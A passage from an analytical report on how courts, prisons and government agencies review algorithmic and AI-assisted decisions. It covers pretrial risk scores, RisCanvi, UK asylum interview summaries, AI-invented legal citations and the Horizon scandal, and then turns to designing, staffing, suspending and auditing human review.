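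The overrides also went in opposite directions, with judges mostly more lenient than the PSA in Dane County and much harsher in Utah. Utah's judges departed from the recommendation in about half of the cases where they saw it, which shows independence but doesn't show that they were right. They may have been harsher because they feared blame if a released defendant committed a crime, whereas few people hear about someone who stayed in jail unnecessarily. A recommendation to release can reduce that fear, because the judge can point to it if something goes wrong.

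Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so it is hard to establish who was right. The random assignment still lets researchers estimate whether the recommendation changed judges' error rate, even without knowing the rate itself. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in Dane County, and found that following the PSA automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. They present these results, which use interim data from one county, as an illustration of their method. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky, differences that a small average effect can hide.

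Judges also differ widely in how often they follow release recommendations. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* reports that 15% of judges follow them less than 40% of the time, while 22% follow them more than 70% of the time. Which judge hears a case may matter more than whether the judge sees a score. Dyevre's research review, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

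### Low disagreement in Catalan prisons

Since 2009, Catalonia's prisons have used RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, to inform decisions on temporary release and parole. Staff may depart from its rating, but Spanish press reports from 2021 said they disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* also reports that staff's evaluations match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. Eticas Foundation's *RisCanvi, an algorithm to predict whether a prisoner will commit a violent offense if temporarily released from jail* takes this to mean that people mostly accept the result by default.

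This could be automation bias, but the same staff interview prisoners and enter the answers from which RisCanvi calculates the risk. A psychologist who thinks a prisoner is dangerous may already have recorded him as impulsive and hostile, in which case the rating partly reflects her own opinion. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to hide the rating from staff in some cases, as they did in Dane County.

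There is also some evidence that agreeing with RisCanvi is reasonable. The computer scientist Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, who calls it the "centerpiece" of the process that leads to a parole request, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) had lay people, students and professionals predict reoffending with and without a machine-learning version of the tool. According to the study's 2022 preprint, the algorithm's support systematically made predictions more accurate. However, the participants were not accountable for the outcomes of real releases.

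The tool still makes many mistakes. Eticas Foundation cites a study of 410 prisoners on temporary release in 2010, in which 42.7% of those rated medium or high risk did not reoffend. That sample is small and old, and the government has since changed the algorithm. Euronews (2024) describes a later audit, based on data from 2015 to 2020, that found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality, but did find that the tool failed to detect the risk from prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison. Staff who disagree with the tool only 3% of the time can't correct many errors of this kind.

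### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office interviews people who claim asylum, and the transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to summarise them for the caseworkers who decide the claims.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024. Caseworkers with summaries took 23 minutes less to review a transcript than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. Checks on a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups. None of the caseworkers interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decision.

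However, specialists had checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% that contained errors or lacked information, so the pilot did not test what happens when a caseworker gets a faulty summary. Even with this check, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. The summaries gave no references to the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for its source.

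The tool went into general use on 27 April 2026. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister responsible said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide (Norris, 2026). If they do, they can't be saving time by skipping evidence. They may be using the summary to refresh their memory of a transcript instead of rereading it, or they may be reading the transcript less carefully. The pilot doesn't distinguish between these because it recorded how long caseworkers said they spent, not which pages they opened.

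Experts no longer check every summary. They checked 0.3% of those produced between April and July, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Open Rights Group. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22%) failed. That is more than twice the failure rate in the pilot, but the checkers may have used a stricter standard or picked summaries they thought were doubtful. The department has not published its marking form.

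Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend this tool and a related one that searches country policy, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The borders inspectorate, which last year found one tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied", may investigate. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) adds that the Home Office has promised updated evaluations. To be useful, the evaluations would have to include faulty summaries and measure how many of the faults caseworkers catch.

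### Court orders that judges withdrew

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals's opinion refusing to dismiss a securities lawsuit contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of other cases. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a state law on diversity programmes named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

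In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, both judges explained what had happened. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, against the rules of his chambers. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from documents in the case. In both chambers, the draft was entered on the public docket before the usual checks were done.

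The chambers had a review process, but nobody made sure that drafts went through it before publication. Neals had told his staff orally that AI was banned and has since put the ban in writing. Wingate now requires a second independent review of every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached. Links to sources in the draft would make this check quicker.

The federal judiciary also issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025 that allows courts to use AI but cautions them against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases. It tells users to verify AI output independently and encourages courts to set their own policies. This leaves much to the discretion of each judge, who may not know which tools her clerks use.

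### Invented citations

Lawyers had been filing citations invented by AI for two years before these orders. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, the court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for relying on precedents that ChatGPT had made up. By November 2025, researcher Damien Charlotin's database had recorded more than 500 court decisions worldwide involving AI-invented material. England and Wales alone had around fifty reported cases when Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools Waives Client Confidentiality And Legal Privilege* appeared in 2026. These counts include only cases where somebody noticed the invented material and a court wrote about it.

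Courts hold lawyers responsible for their work whatever tools they use. The immigration tribunal that made that ruling has changed its judicial review claim form, so a lawyer must now sign a statement that each cited authority exists, can be found using the citation, and supports the argument. A lawyer who signs falsely should expect to be referred to their regulator, as should a supervisor who fails to make the necessary checks.

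An opponent can check the first two points in a legal database within a minute. To check the third, she has to read the case. Neither check finds a relevant case that the tool left out. The same problem arises when a summary omits something or when litigation teams let software discard documents. Some of these teams sample the discarded documents to look for mistakes.

### Horizon and evidence produced by software

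Defendants in the UK Post Office scandal had good reason to look for errors in the software but lacked the means to find them. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself brought about 700 of these prosecutions.

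Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records as evidence. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works correctly unless there is evidence that it doesn't. The presumption avoids the need to call an expert about every till receipt when nobody seriously doubts the machine. But it meant that sub-postmasters had to produce evidence of a fault while the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that might reveal one.

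Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was charged with theft over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's records. A jury convicted her in 2010, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Many others pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge, so no court tested the figures in their cases.

Only a joint lawsuit by 555 claimants brought enough of the evidence together. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and that Fujitsu could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute.

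Reform of the presumption has been slow. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on changing it. The call closed that April, but the presumption was still in place at the end of the year. One difficulty is defining which software needs proof that it works, without making prosecutors prove the same for every phone and breathalyser.

A proposed US rule, Federal Rule of Evidence 707, would address some of the same problems. When a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, the judge would apply the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments. Public comment closed in February 2026. The rule still needs Supreme Court approval and review by Congress, so it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. It might not have helped Misra much, because a judge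 can assess reliability only if somebody discloses how the system has failed before.

### What each forum can catch

Each of these outputs gives opponents and higher courts something different to work with.

| Output | Opposing party | Reasons or record | Higher authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS score at sentencing | Sees the score but not the weights | Judge must give independent factors | Appeal court |
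| Pretrial recommendation in Utah | Takes no part in the first decision | A short paper file | A later hearing |
| Asylum summary | Claimant does not see it | Refusal letter, without the summary | Tribunal |
| AI-drafted court order | Both sides read the order | The published order | Appeal court |
| Invented citation | Can look it up | The citation itself | Court or regulator |
| Horizon figures | Could not get the records | A jury gives no reasons | Court of Appeal, years later |

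The mistakes in the withdrawn orders came to light within weeks because the lawyers knew the cases, had an interest in finding mistakes, and could compare the orders with the sources. An asylum claimant has the same interest, but she can't compare her interview with a summary she never sees. If she appeals, a tribunal can look at her evidence afresh. A wrong grant of asylum is less likely to come to light, because the recipient has no reason to appeal.

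Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges are also allowed to use Microsoft Copilot to summarise evidence, list disputed issues and fill in decision templates. They may not use it for analysis and remain responsible for the judgment. But with 104,400 appeals waiting and two weeks to write each decision, they have good reason to use what it produces. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* describes government plans to give lawyers in criminal cases AI research assistants and judges a separate tool to help identify cases ready for trial.

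Suppose a claimant says once, on page 38 of her transcript, that she reported an attack to the police. The caseworker, her lawyer and the judge each rely on a summary, and each summary has a 10% chance of leaving the police report out. If the omissions are independent, all three miss it in one case in 1,000. Now suppose the tools behave as one in a share $\rho$ of cases and independently in the rest. With $q$ as the chance of an omission, the chance that all three miss it is

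$$\rho q+(1-\rho)q^3$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, this is about 5%, or fifty times as high. Nobody seems to have measured $\rho$ for the tools that courts use. It may be lower than 0.5, because a claimant's lawyer will ask her tool for facts that help the claim, while a caseworker may ask for a neutral summary. But products from different companies can run on the same model, so a lawyer who buys a different brand doesn't necessarily get an independent reading.

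When everybody uses similar tools, the opposing party is the first safeguard to fail, because their lawyer no longer offers an independent reading of the evidence. Published reasons do little to reveal the omission, since a judge who doesn't know about the police report can write a clear and consistent decision without it. Judges can ask Copilot whether a draft deals with everything in the summaries of the evidence and submissions, but the draft will pass if those summaries leave out the police report. A higher court can still correct a mistake of law, but it will probably miss the report too unless someone there reads the transcript.

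Invented citations remain easier to catch than omissions, because anyone can look them up in a database that doesn't depend on the tool. The missing police report can be caught only by checking the summary against the interview transcript or the claimant's own memory. She could quickly point out the omission, but Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office doesn't tell claimants that it has used AI to summarise their case.

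## Designing the human review and the fallback

A reviewer can catch an omission from an asylum summary by reading the interview transcript, but few institutions can check everything their software produces this way. They have to choose whether people review every case, only some cases, or the system as a whole through tests, samples and limits on its use. Many laws and policies rely on a person to review each case, but that review can make decisions worse, particularly when the software is good.

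### When a reviewer improves decisions

Suppose software gives the right answer in a share $a$ of yes-or-no cases. A reviewer overrides a share $c$ of its wrong answers and a share $s$ of its right ones. The final decision is then right in a share

$$a(1-s)+(1-a)c$$

of cases, and the review improves accuracy only if

$$\frac{c}{s}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

A reviewer who catches 40% of the software's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its right answers raises accuracy from 80% to 84%. If the software is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer lowers accuracy to about 92%, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to wrongly override.

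Experiments show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. Compared with that same baseline, the combination did 0.46 better when people outperformed the AI and 0.54 worse when the AI outperformed people.

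Vaccaro and colleagues cite one team's experiments, in which participants did three tasks with the same interface. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people scored 55%, and the two together scored 69%. At classifying birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together scored 90%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

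Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI. Across 171 results, they found a loss of 0.35 when people and AI worked together, compared with the better of the two alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which offers some support for giving reviewers a separate job instead of having them repeat the software's. But the comparison is exploratory, and AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, while the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

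An office can't tell from laboratory averages what it should do, but it could compare its software alone, its reviewers alone, and the two together on a few hundred past cases with known answers. If the software alone does best, checking every case probably wastes the reviewers' time, and they would do more good working on unusual cases or testing the system.

### Green's case against oversight rules

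*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

Green's first objection is that people can't reliably do what these policies require. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Agencies also tend to adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

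His second objection is that the promise of a reviewer makes a bad system easier to adopt and gives its owners someone to blame. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators did make mistakes, but the department's leaders had chosen to give them that system.

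Green proposes that an agency explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned review works. The public would have to review and approve the proposal before the agency could use the system. If an agency trusts software only because it expects staff to override it often, he thinks the agency should improve the software or stop using it.

One reply is that reviewers sometimes do the job well. Green himself acknowledges the example of the child-welfare workers who resisted wrong scores, and a more recent example is the university admissions officers who were barely swayed by theirs. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the EU AI Act should require tests of human oversight because it works in some settings and fails in others. Walter (2023) would use human overseers only where they are proven to prevent harm in the case at hand.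 Both positions are close to Green's, since he would also allow review that the evidence supports.

A more basic disagreement is about what the review is for. A claimant may want a person to consider her circumstances even if this doesn't make decisions more accurate on average. Green recognises the value of discretion, but objects that policies require consistency from the software and flexibility from the reviewer without any measure of success. An institution can partly address this objection by giving reviewers a specific task, such as looking for relevant facts that the software didn't have.

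Removing the reviewer doesn't improve a bad system either, and Green doesn't recommend it. His argument is strongest against an agency that has never tested its reviewers and uses their presence to defend its software.

### Overrides that do harm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime. It compared the rate of such misconduct among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same share of defendants, so leniency alone did not make a judge look inaccurate.

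The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use the defendants whom more lenient judges released to estimate what detained defendants would have done if freed.

In one study, judges' overrides of an algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than a coin flip. The other 10% beat the algorithm.

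The better judges were about as experienced as the weaker ones, but much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the information available to the algorithm in similar ways, but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

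These estimates come from one city and depend on extrapolating to people who were never released. The trial in Dane County, by contrast, found signs that following the algorithm automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. Even so, the bail study is good evidence that frequent overrides don't make a review effective.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers would correct discriminatory advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or loan, and earned more if a chosen applicant did well at sums or repaid more money.

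Some participants decided alone, while others saw grades from one of two AI systems. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" one used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants how their system worked and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair and the generic system equally often. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This gender bias disappeared with the fair system but turned into a bias against women with the generic one. The fair system did not remove the bias over nationality. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

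Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, these reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The generic system still pushed their choices towards men. An employer that saw so much disagreement might wrongly conclude that its reviewers were keeping the system in check.

The experiment was a harsh test in that participants saw the same six characteristics as the generic system and couldn't consult a fuller file, so they had little to add. In follow-up interviews, they said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override.

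### Building a better review

If an institution decides that people should review individual files, it can still improve their chances of doing it well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) draws on earlier research that lists four things an overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to use it, a fit state to work in, and the motivation to do the job properly. A job title gives an overseer at most the power to intervene.

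The reviewer could record a provisional judgment before she sees the software's output. Green considers this promising and cites experiments in which it improved people's decisions. The record also shows what she thought before the output could influence her. But this step takes time, and it achieves little if she has read only a summary written by the software, because that summary is itself an output.

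She therefore needs the full file. The best bail judges did well by using information that the algorithm lacked. Lee and colleagues cite a trial at Georgia State University in which an estimated two-thirds of student advisers' interventions plausibly drew on knowledge from outside the algorithm. The weaker bail judges also had extra information, but they gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. A short list of facts to look for could help. For a home-care request like Mrs Smith's, the list would include any recent fall, whether or not it appears in the summary.

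Many institutions also show reviewers an explanation of the output, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit, while their 2026 analysis found that people improved more when the AI gave explanations. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

Accepting a system's recommendation should take a reviewer about as much effort as rejecting it. The Home Office's IPIC tool seems not to meet this standard, since officials reportedly have to explain only their rejections. According to Privacy International, the tool's training materials refer to recommendations about deportation and immigration bail conditions, so accepting one without good reason could do serious harm.

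Suppose officials must explain rejections but not acceptances, and each explanation takes four minutes. An official who rejects ten recommendations a day spends 40 minutes more on writing than one who accepts them all. The Home Office says it has no targets for either answer, which would remove one source of pressure, but rejecting recommendations would still take the extra time.

Asking people to explain why they reject a tool's advice has some merit, because their reasons can reveal faults in the tool and the request may deter careless overrides like those of the weaker bail judges. An institution can keep this benefit by asking for a one-sentence reason, drawn from the file, for every decision, whether or not it follows the advice. At a minute each, 180 decisions would take three hours. Making overrides harder doesn't always make people defer to the tool. The child-welfare workers, for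 example, overrode wrong scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval.

A second reader can catch some of what the first misses, but she will catch less if she sees the first reader's conclusion or relies on the same faulty summary. The Swedish screening trial reserved second readers for the riskiest tenth of scans, and a benefits agency could reserve them for refusals that would be hard to undo. The agency should also send them some files on which the first reviewer agreed with the software, because if only overrides get a second reading, disagreeing with the software again becomes harder than agreeing with it.

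Reviewers also need protection from penalties. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies bail judges who received a recommendation in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. One version of the paper suggests that recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes, so Albright sees the advice as changing incentives as well as predictions.

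Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. The extra deference barely changed misconduct by defendants, so the judges seem to have been protecting themselves from criticism.

A reviewer in an office faces similar incentives if her manager investigates every override that goes wrong but blames the software when she agrees with it and the decision goes wrong. The manager should investigate both kinds of case in the same way and judge the reviewer on what she could have known at the time. Performance targets should not include override counts, because a minimum would encourage arbitrary disagreement and a maximum would encourage deference.

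Finally, reviewers need the authority to change both the outcome and its consequences. An officer who can reverse a benefit refusal but can't stop the agency from collecting the resulting debt has only part of that authority. But the bail study is a reason not to give every reviewer unlimited discretion. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching others the methods of the most skilled decision-makers and, where that fails, constraining the least skilled. Seniority wouldn't show which reviewers are skilled, so an institution needs evidence of how each reviewer's past overrides turned out.

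Until it has that evidence, a benefits agency could let one reviewer override the software in a claimant's favour, but require a second reader for an override against the claimant. In another study by Albright, which Lee and colleagues cite, Kentucky judges replaced recommended bail terms with harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. A second reader might question such overrides. The rule is less suitable for bail, because a mistake in the defendant's favour can lead to somebody else being injured.

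### How many files a team can review

All these improvements take time, so an institution has to calculate how many files its reviewers can handle. Six reviewers who each work six hours a day have 2,160 minutes in total, enough to review 180 files at 12 minutes each. If 900 files arrive in a day, they have 2.4 minutes for each, which is enough to read a half-page summary and sign a letter but not to form an independent view of a long file.

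In workshops, Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline answers or on the kinds of mistakes they thought the AI tended to make. The workshops were small and recorded participants' experience rather than how many errors they caught, but they suggest how reviewers respond when they are given more than they can check.

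The institution with 900 files has three honest options.

| Option | Reviewers needed | Files reviewed for 12 minutes | Other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add staff | 30 | 900 | None |
| Narrow the intake | 6 | 180 | 720 stay outside the system |
| Admit that it has delegated | 6 | 180 | Software decides 720 |

The agency could narrow the intake by using the software for only one type of claim and handling the rest as it did before, if it still has the staff. Raising the cut-off so that the software flags fewer claims would also reduce the reviewers' workload, but the software would then clear the unflagged claims by itself, which is a form of delegation.

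If the agency delegates, it should say so in writing, test the software on those 720 files, and accept any legal duties that apply to automated decisions. It could then use 120 of its 180 reviews for the most serious or unusual cases and 60 for a random selection from the rest, because reviewing only cases that look difficult would miss errors in the others.

The figure of 180 is also optimistic. If recording a first judgment adds three minutes per file and one file in five gets a second full reading, the average file takes 18 minutes and the team can handle only 120. Test cases seeded with known errors would take more time. The agency should plan for a busy day and decide beforehand what happens to files over the limit. Leaving them until the next day is usually better than having everyone read faster, unless the delay would harm the person concerned.

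### Suspending the system

A reviewer can reject one bad output, but someone must also be able to stop the system if it produces many. Stopping it is practical only if staff can work without it. A UK border watchlist, though not an AI adviser, shows what can happen when an institution replaces a system without a working way to correct errors.

The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* describes how the Home Office switched to a new platform, Helios, on 2 October 2024. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected mistakes in real time. Under Helios, only the owner of the original data could correct a record, and staff had no dedicated way to report a mistake. Managers also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify which record needed correcting.

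In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer correct the relevant records. The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system more than a year after the launch. By March 2026, staff had used it to report over 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. Border officers had wrongly detained people for extra checks because of such errors. The department could have limited the damage by testing the new correction process with a few real mistakes and keeping the old process until the new one worked.

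An institution that relies on advisory software needs to practise working without it. Suppose an agency's six reviewers take 40 minutes per file without the software and can together handle 54 files a day. If each works this way one day in 20, the team completes 126 fewer files a month out of 3,600, a reduction of 3.5%. This practice maintains the reviewers' skills and shows the agency how long the work takes without the software. The agency also needs a rule for the files its reviewers can't get to during an outage. A benefits agency, for example, might keep paying existing claimants and refuse nobody until an officer has read the notes.

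The agency should set the conditions for suspension before launch, when managers don't yet depend on the system. It might have reviewers decide 100 random files from scratch each week and suspend the system if six or more contain a serious error. If the true error rate is an acceptable 2%, this rule would cause a false alarm about 1.5% of weeks. If the rate rises to 8%, the rule has an 82% chance of stopping the system in the first week.

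But at 40 minutes per file, these checks would take 37% of the team's time. The six reviewers might have to spread the 100 files over a month, which would delay any warning. Other conditions don't require a sample. For example, the agency could suspend summaries as soon as someone finds that they leave out a whole type of document, such as specialists' letters, and keep using the rest of the system if it doesn't depend on them.

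One named person should be able to order the suspension, with a deputy for when she is away. She shouldn't be responsible for delivering the savings that justified buying the system. The Australian and Dutch governments had built such savings into their budgets, which gave managers a reason to keep the systems running. She also needs to know which decisions the agency has made since the system last passed a check, so that staff can reopen them.

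To support the review and the fallback, the contract with the supplier should let the institution export its data and past outputs in a usable format, during the contract and after it ends. It should also require the supplier to give notice of changes, perhaps 60 days, and let the institution run both versions on the same past cases before it switches. The notice and the comparison matter even if the new version is equally accurate, since it may still rank many people differently.

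Suppliers can reasonably insist on installing urgent security fixes at once, provided they tell the institution the same day. They may also charge for keeping an old version running. But if the institution still has to pay for a minimum number of cases while the system is off, its managers have another reason to switch it back on too early. The contract should waive that minimum when the system is suspended for faulty output. It should also set in advance the price of the supplier's help with moving to another system.

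## Measuring and auditing who decides

An agency can give its reviewers full files, enough time and a way to suspend the software, and still not know whether the reviewers change its decisions. The easiest checks use records the agency already has, but they can mostly show only that a review isn't working. Better evidence takes more effort, because someone has to plant errors, hide the software's outputs from reviewers or reopen cases it cleared.

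### Override rates and review times

Suppose the software gets 8% of cases wrong and reviewers override it in 0.5%. Even if every override corrects a mistake, they correct at most one mistake in sixteen. With $o$ as the override rate and $\varepsilon$ as the software's error rate,

$$\text{share of errors corrected}\le\frac{o}{\varepsilon}$$

The same comparison can also show that reviewers override too often. If the software is wrong in 2% of yes-or-no cases and reviewers override it in 10% of them, at least eight in ten overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one.

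Both calculations require the error rate. The agency can estimate it by having people decide a random sample of cases from the full files without seeing the system's output. It can't estimate the rate from appeals, because many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal.

An overall override rate can also hide differences between reviewers. If ten reviewers handle equal numbers of cases, a rate of 0.5% could mean that one overrides the AI in 5% of cases and the other nine never do.

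Review time limits how much a reviewer could have read. The most useful check is whether this time rises with file length. If reviewers typically spend four minutes on both a 10-page file and a 140-page file, they are probably reading only the summary. But a computer log records how long a file was open, and staff who know that managers watch the log can leave files open while they do something else. A short review may also be good if the case is easy. Institutions can therefore use review times to identify files that nobody could have reviewed properly, but not to confirm that a proper review took place.

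### Seeded test cases

Seeded test cases measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, which the override rate can only put a limit on. The agency places cases with known errors among real ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 48 of 60, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 88%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side would take about 250 test cases.

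Results for individual reviewers are far less certain. A reviewer who catches three out of five errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 23% to 88%, so disciplining her over that result would be unfair. The agency also needs to include some test cases in which the output is correct, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise score 100%.

A catch rate measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that testers planted. Reviewers who notice a wrong income figure may still not notice that a summary leaves out a specialist's letter. Mistakes the agency has found in its past cases, with personal details changed, make better tests than invented ones.

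Accredited forensic laboratories must test their analysts' proficiency, but the analysts usually know when they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* cites research that found these tests too easy and found that analysts may behave differently during them. In a 1977 US study, laboratories received both declared tests and test samples disguised as routine work. They made more false positives and more false negatives on the disguised samples.

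*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center disguises tests of its analysts as real cases. Its quality staff invent suspects, obtain case numbers from the police records system, pack the evidence as the police do and deliver it to the police property room. Analysts could at first see who had requested each test, so the quality staff had to ask a police officer to send the request. Later, several officers let the staff submit requests under the officers' names.

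From 2015 to 2018 the staff submitted 973 such samples, and analysts recognised 51 of them, or about 5%. Some analysts may have guessed that a sample was a test without saying so. The Houston analysts were examining evidence, not checking software, so an agency can't use their results to estimate how many errors its own reviewers would catch. But the results suggest that an institution can hide most of its tests if it copies its own paperwork carefully.

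Reviewers who recognise test cases make the catch rate look too high. Suppose reviewers catch the errors in 48 of 60 test cases, or 80%, but they recognise 12 of the 60 as tests and catch all 12 of those errors. Among the 48 cases they didn't recognise, they caught 36 errors, or 75%. The agency can make this correction only if it asks reviewers to report any case they suspect is a test.

It should also tell reviewers that it runs tests, but not which cases are tests, and make sure a test can't affect anyone outside. Houston restricts its fake fingerprints to a local database and keeps its test DNA out of the national one. A benefits agency would have to stop a fictional claim from producing a real payment, debt or fraud report.

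Tests also take reviewers' time. At 12 minutes each, 60 cases take 12 hours. In an emergency department, a fictional patient could delay care for a real one, so a hospital should test staff on old records away from the live queue, even though the staff will know they are being tested.

### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

An agency may be able to estimate the software's influence without planting anything if the software's recommendation changes at a fixed score. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. Suppose a lender's software recommends refusing applicants who score below 640, and people review applications on both sides of that line. Applicants who score 635 to 639 should be much like those who score 640 to 644. If reviewers refuse 62% of the first group and 21% of the second, the gap of 41 percentage points is an estimate of the software's influence on decisions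 near the line.

Some of that gap would exist without the recommendation, because the second group is slightly more creditworthy. If refusals normally fall by one percentage point for each extra point of score, the five-point difference between the groups' average scores accounts for 5 of the 41 percentage points. The other 36 come from whatever changes at a score of 640.

That may include more than the recommendation. If low-scoring applications also come with a drafted refusal letter, the lender can't separate the effect of the letter from that of the advice. If nobody reviews the cases on one side of the line, as with the benefits claims that scored below 0.70, the gap measures the whole process and is weak evidence of whether officers defer to the software.

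The method also fails if staff know the cut-off and adjust an applicant's stated income to get him over it. Unusually many applicants just above 640 would be a warning sign. Even a sound estimate applies only near the cut-off, where reviewers have the least reason to disagree with the software. They may be much more independent when an applicant with a score of 560 has an obviously good explanation for it.

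### Hiding the output at random

Randomly withholding the AI's output is the clearest way to measure its influence on cases that people review. The agency hides the output in a random share of cases and compares decisions made with and without it. If reviewers deny 30% of claims when they see the output and 12% when they don't, the output raises the denial rate by 18 percentage points. On balance, it accounts for three in five of the denials made when reviewers see it. With 500 claims in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 13 to 23 points. Researchers used this method to measure how much pretrial recommendations influenced judges in Dane County and Utah.

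The 18 points are a net figure, so the output might cause 20 points of new denials and prevent 2 points of others. The comparison also can't show which decisions were right, because reviewers without the output may have paid claims they should have refused. To find out, the agency needs people to independently decide a sample of claims from both groups.

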